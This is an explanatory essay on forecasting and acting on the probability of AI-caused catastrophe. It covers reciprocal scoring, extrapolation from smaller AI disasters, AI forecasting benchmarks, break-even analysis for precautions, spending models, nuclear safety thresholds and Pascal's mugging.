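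Forecasters using this method can also agree on a bad answer. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these answers would win the prize, and nobody could gain by switching alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three will do the modeling anyway, the other two have to do it as well to match.

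In the experiment with members of the public that Karger described, participants predicted in early June 2021 the end-of-month values of ten quantities, such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. On a scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching superforecasters and −0.34 for the rest.

A second measure, which used people's forecasts from the 5th to the 95th percentile, favored the group rewarded for accuracy by −0.61 to −0.51. But this measure added up the squared distance of each percentile from the truth, so people scored best by giving the same number for all five percentiles. Because it penalized people for expressing uncertainty, it is weak evidence about how reciprocal scoring affects forecasts of extreme outcomes.

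The bigger limitation is that all ten questions resolved within four weeks. Participants could find good evidence about the answer, and could expect superforecasters to find it too. For extinction by 2100, the easiest way to predict what superforecasters will say is to look up what they said last time. A participant who believes the risk is 10 percent but expects the other team's median to be 0.4 percent will earn more by reporting 0.4 percent. If enough people reason this way, the teams will agree closely even if their estimate is wrong.

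Karger and colleagues recognize this danger and rely on recruiting forecasters known to be unbiased. But part of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over whether the forecasters are biased. Participants also have no reason to use information they think the other team lacks. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent. Large teams won't help if the fact is a confidential test result inside an AI company.

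Agreement between teams can also come from a shared source. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save, and gave similar answers. Scott Alexander was impressed, but noted in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that both teams could have found the same leading paper and reported its results.

Reciprocal scoring is most useful alongside questions that will eventually resolve. Karger and colleagues (2022), who call the reciprocal score a "silver standard", suggest asking people each time to forecast both the outcome and other people's forecasts. Organizers could then check years later whether those who predicted other people's forecasts well also predicted the outcomes well.

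### Reasoning upward from smaller losses

Another substitute is to forecast AI accidents and attacks that are small enough to happen within a few years. One question in the LEAP survey is whether AI will cause an event by 2031 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Suppose a skeptic says 5 percent and a worried forecaster says 50 percent. The result would favor the worried forecaster by 10 to 1 if the event happens and the skeptic by 1.9 to 1 if it doesn't. It would take about 70 non-events to favor a forecast of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by the same 1.9 to 1.

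Extrapolating from there to a global catastrophe requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that over a decade AI causes ten disasters that each kill at least 100 people, and that the number of disasters falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. The table shows how the chance of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people in the next decade depends on how many of the ten killed at least 1,000.

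| Disasters that killed at least 1,000 | Implied chance of one that kills 800 million |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 400 |
| 2 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 800,000 |

Two accidents more or fewer change the answer by a factor of about 2,000, and luck alone could easily account for two accidents.

Scoring the forecasts can't remove this uncertainty. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that proper scoring rules cannot reliably separate forecasts by how they treat the most extreme outcomes. A forecaster who is right about ordinary losses but badly wrong about how quickly extreme losses become rarer as they get larger can still score almost as well on average as a perfect forecaster. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that using a whole class of scoring rules doesn't solve the problem, and develops separate checks for forecasts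 of extreme events, though these still need some extreme events to compare with the forecasts.

The largest AI disasters may also have different causes from the small ones. A chatbot that gives fatal medical advice fails because it is not competent enough, while an AI system would have to be extremely competent to take over the world. A long record of chatbot failures would therefore be little help in estimating the risk of a takeover. Some LEAP experts argued that smaller disasters could lead to rules that prevent larger ones, so more accidents now might mean less risk later.

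Insurers face a similar lack of records with terrorism. For years the US government has required them to price hypothetical attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could produce useful estimates of a given scenario's cost, but its likelihood would remain largely a matter of judgment.

Smaller losses are more useful for testing a person's reasoning than for calculating the risk of extinction. Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early-warning questions that are each closely linked to the long-run outcome but only weakly to one another. Ten questions about benchmark scores would mostly measure the same thing. A better group might cover one cyberattack, one failure of human oversight and one government response. A skeptic who expects governments to contain the damage would then be making a prediction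 about the next five years that could be publicly proved wrong.

### AI systems that forecast

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions without tiring, and now do so about as well as skilled people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system came from the startup Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute had earlier extrapolated, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that AI systems would reach parity in November.

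ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about regularly published figures such as share prices, and in May, AI systems matched superforecasters on them. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone. The newest AI systems had not answered the same questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they were shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten those prices.

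*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent contest, in which ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary questions that resolve soon.

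This is much weaker evidence about rare events. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the early part of simulated epidemics where cases rose exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The more capable models made worse forecasts. They identified the exponential growth and extended it, so their high-end estimates were far above what happened. When the growth was linear before the fall, more capable models did better, as usual. The researchers found the same problem in real data on Covid, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

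Knowing more about the subject helped only sometimes. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but still extrapolated the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A Brier score at a single threshold can hide such errors, because a forecast that prices will pass some level gets the same score whether they pass it slightly or by a factor of a million. Merrill and colleagues found that scoring the same forecasts at a single threshold could make the more capable models look better. The usual forecasting benchmarks, including ForecastBench, score yes-or-no questions this way.

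Conditional questions are another weak point. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. This matters for the AIRO dashboard because it asks its models how the risk would change if AI advanced faster.

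The institute is studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can repeat this many times to see how often each outcome follows, which nobody can do with the real world. Passing this test would show only that a system understands cause and effect in a game.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on forecasts of AI progress, and both people and AI systems have a poor record of predicting that progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd reports that AI solved one in September.

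## When a difference in probability changes what should be done

We may never know whether 0.1 or 1 percent was the better forecast of an AI catastrophe. Many decisions don't depend on the answer, because the same action is best at either probability. The difference affects whether to take a precaution only if the break-even probability, above which the precaution is worth taking, lies between the two figures.

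Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction e of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, each of which would cause a loss of L. Then

break-even probability = C / (e × L).

The minister who could spend $2 billion on a sure defense against a $100 billion cyberattack should do so if the chance of the attack is above 2 percent. Few precautions are that reliable. Suppose instead that she could send inspectors into AI companies for ten years, and that this would prevent one AI catastrophe in ten. A catastrophe would cost the country $10 trillion. Her three advisers put the chance of one in those years at 0.1, 2 and 20 percent, so they value the inspections at $1 billion, $20 billion and $200 billion. The table shows what each adviser should recommend.

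| Cost of inspections | Break-even probability | Adviser at 0.1% | Adviser at 2% | Adviser at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.05% | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| $10 billion | 1% | Don't | Inspect | Inspect |
| $100 billion | 10% | Don't | Don't | Inspect |

If inspections cost $10 billion, the advisers who put the risk of catastrophe at 2 and 20 percent would both recommend them, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the adviser at 0.1 percent would not. If inspections cost $100 billion, the advisers at 0.1 and 2 percent would both recommend against them. The adviser at 20 percent would still be in favor, so the advisers at 2 and 20 percent would now have to settle their disagreement.

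People who disagree about p(doom) should therefore name a decision and estimate its break-even probability before arguing about whose estimate is right. If their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point, they can turn to other questions, such as how well the precaution works. If inspections prevented only one catastrophe in 100, the break-even probability at a cost of $10 billion would rise from 1 to 10 percent. Even a small disagreement can put people on opposite sides, as it would for advisers at 0.9 and 1.1 percent, but then the wrong choice costs little. At 1.1 percent, the inspections are worth only $1 billion more than they cost.

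### How much to spend

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on precautions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

Jones assumes that the danger comes once, in about ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. He gives no weight to future generations. The first four rows of the table are his results, and the last row comes from putting 20 percent into his equation.

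| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | about 46% |

On these assumptions, the break-even risk is about 0.24 percent. Just above that, the best amount to spend climbs quickly. At higher risks it rises much more slowly than the risk, because the first dollars do the most good and each further dollar is harder to spare. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent would disagree about the size of the program by a factor of two, but both would want far more than anyone spends now. Even 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an interview with Jones.

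The estimate depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

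### Eight million lives

Timothy Gowers put the value of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points at eight million lives. He gave the figure in October 2026 while explaining why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman set up after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be about extinction, but his calculation doesn't depend on an estimate of the total risk. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 20 to 19.9 percent or from 2 to 1.9 percent.

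A person's p(doom) matters again if the work removes a share of the risk instead of a fixed amount. Suppose the institute would remove 1/200 of the risk. Someone whose p(doom) is 20 percent would expect it to save 8.2 million lives, someone at 2 percent 820,000, and someone at 0.1 percent 41,000. All three should probably support it, since saving even 41,000 lives would be extraordinary for a research institute. They might still doubt that mathematicians can reduce the risk by even that much. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

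The 2022 tournament gives some evidence that people with different estimates can agree on priorities. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that both experts and superforecasters would give AI a larger share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time than any other risk. The superforecasters chose this even though they put the probability of AI-caused extinction at only 0.38 percent and thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

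A third question asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. In their final answers, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar and the institute suggest that forecasters saw AI as underfunded compared with other dangers. If so, both the probability of each danger and the amount already spent on it influenced them. We can't tell from these questions whether superforecasters would rather spend the money on AI safety or on schools, because every option was a catastrophic risk.

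### What nuclear regulators accept

In some industries, regulators set thresholds in advance. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for each kind of risk. Above the upper level, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Below the lower level, inspectors don't press for improvements. The yearly figures in the table come from a 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The last column shows what each would add up to by the end of 2100.

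| Risk | Level | Per year | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a given member of the public | Upper | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Death of a given member of the public | Lower | 1 in 1 million | 0.007% |
| Accidents at one site kill 100 or more people | Upper | 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% |
| Accidents at one site kill 100 or more people | Lower | 1 in 10 million | 0.0007% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is below the upper level for an individual's death, and the AI experts' 3 percent is above it. Both are well above the upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people. That level is the closer comparison, though it is still lenient for an event that would kill everybody. AI would fail that standard on either estimate, so the difference the two groups spent four months arguing about would not change the result.

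The comparison has limits. ONR's levels guide inspectors and have no legal force. They also apply to calculated risks at plants whose parts engineers can test, while the forecasts of extinction are degrees of belief. A society might also accept more danger from AI than from a power station if it expected much larger benefits.

AI companies rarely state the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company can announce that a model has crossed one of these thresholds without stating a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

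### Pascal's mugging

Extinction would be such a large loss that even a tiny reduction in its probability can justify a large expense. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $82 quadrillion. A $100 million institute would then be worth funding if it cut the probability of extinction by just over one in a billion. Counting everyone who might live in future centuries would make the required reduction much smaller.

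Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a thought experiment that takes this to its extreme. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless somebody hands over five dollars. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, the victim is a man called Pascal, who values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000 and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, he can expect to gain 1,000 happy days, so he should hand over the wallet. If he is more skeptical, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

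*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the problem can arise without magic. In its example, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it.

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people who always follow expected value can be almost certain to end up poor and close to death, because they keep paying for prizes they will never win. He would ignore such chances however large the prize. Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* explains that this rule blocks the mugging, but argues that people who adopt it should still care about the far future. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good reasons to round a very low probability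 down to zero. That would apply to the survey respondents who answered "1 in 30 million" but may only have meant "very unlikely".

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that refusing to pursue tiny chances of vast rewards has worse consequences than pursuing them. One consequence is having to turn down trades that look attractive. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99 percent chance of saving 1,000. They might then accept a slightly lower chance of saving a million, and so on. If each trade multiplies the probability by 0.99, it falls below one in a million after 1,375 trades. Anyone who ignores chances that small has to refuse one of the trades, though each looks much like the one before.

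A probability cutoff also makes decisions depend on trivial differences. With a threshold of one in a million, a chance of 1.01 in a million counts in full, while a chance of 0.99 in a million is ignored. Christian Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that a general refusal to gamble on tiny probabilities conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't be circular.

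Wilkinson and Tarsney show that ignoring probabilities below a cutoff has bad consequences, but paying any stranger who makes a big enough promise seems at least as bad. Most arguments about AI can avoid this choice. An estimate of 1 percent or more is in the range where people buy insurance and wear seat belts, far above any cutoff that would be useful for refusing such strangers. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2070 from comparisons such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. His estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, and he concluded that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion would face the choice, but would first have to show that the chance of a mistake in their argument doesn't raise that estimate.

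Even if a catastrophe is likely, a particular person may have little chance of preventing it. If 10,000 researchers together cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each reduces it by an average of one in 10 million. If they all ignored chances below one in a million, none of them would do the work, and the whole reduction would be lost. The EA Forum page compares such work to voting, since a single vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election. Applying the cutoff to the group's combined effect avoids losing the reduction, unless the group's own chance of success is also below the cutoff.

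Governments can keep the stakes finite by counting only the people they serve today. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Counting all future generations would imply that people today should accept extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government can't impose. If only the present population counts, a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth about $82,000, and a Pascal's mugger can't raise that figure by promising a larger payoff.

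### When the precaution is dangerous too

Precautions can cause harm as well as cost money. Delaying AI might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Jones mentions research suggesting that faster growth could be safer if it gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase existential risk.

Suppose a pause in AI development would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a quarter but add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe from other causes. Even if the pause cost no money, it would reduce the total risk only if the probability of an AI catastrophe without a pause were above 0.8 percent, because a quarter of 0.8 is 0.2.

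| Risk from AI without a pause | Reduction in AI risk | Added risk from other causes | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 0.2 points | −4.8 points |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | −0.3 points |
| 0.1% | 0.025 points | 0.2 points | +0.175 points |

The added 0.2 points is as much a judgment as the risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts that powerful AI might lower the risks from pandemics and nuclear war, but says it could also raise those risks by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. It estimates the danger from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude larger than the other risks AI could reduce. That estimate would make the pause look much better, but only to a reader who already accepts a high estimate for AI.

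Avoiding the risks of AI can also mean giving up its benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a world without transformative AI, where the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year, with a gamble on AI that either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30 percent. If extra wealth soon adds very little to people's well-being, the gamble is worth taking only when the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If every doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, the break-even risk is about 45 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent should both reject the gamble on the first assumption and accept it on the second, so they would do better to argue about the value of wealth than about the risk.

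The break-even risk also depends on what the comparison includes. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. *'The AI Dilemma'* extends that model by adding the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth that doesn't come from AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Any rule for small probabilities has to apply to the risks of acting as well as the risks of not acting. A skeptic who dismisses a one in a million risk from AI can't consistently oppose a safety law because of a one in a million chance that it leads to tyranny. Someone who wants a ban because of a tiny chance that AI causes extinction also has to count the tiny chance that the ban does, for example by leaving humanity without a technology it later needs to survive.
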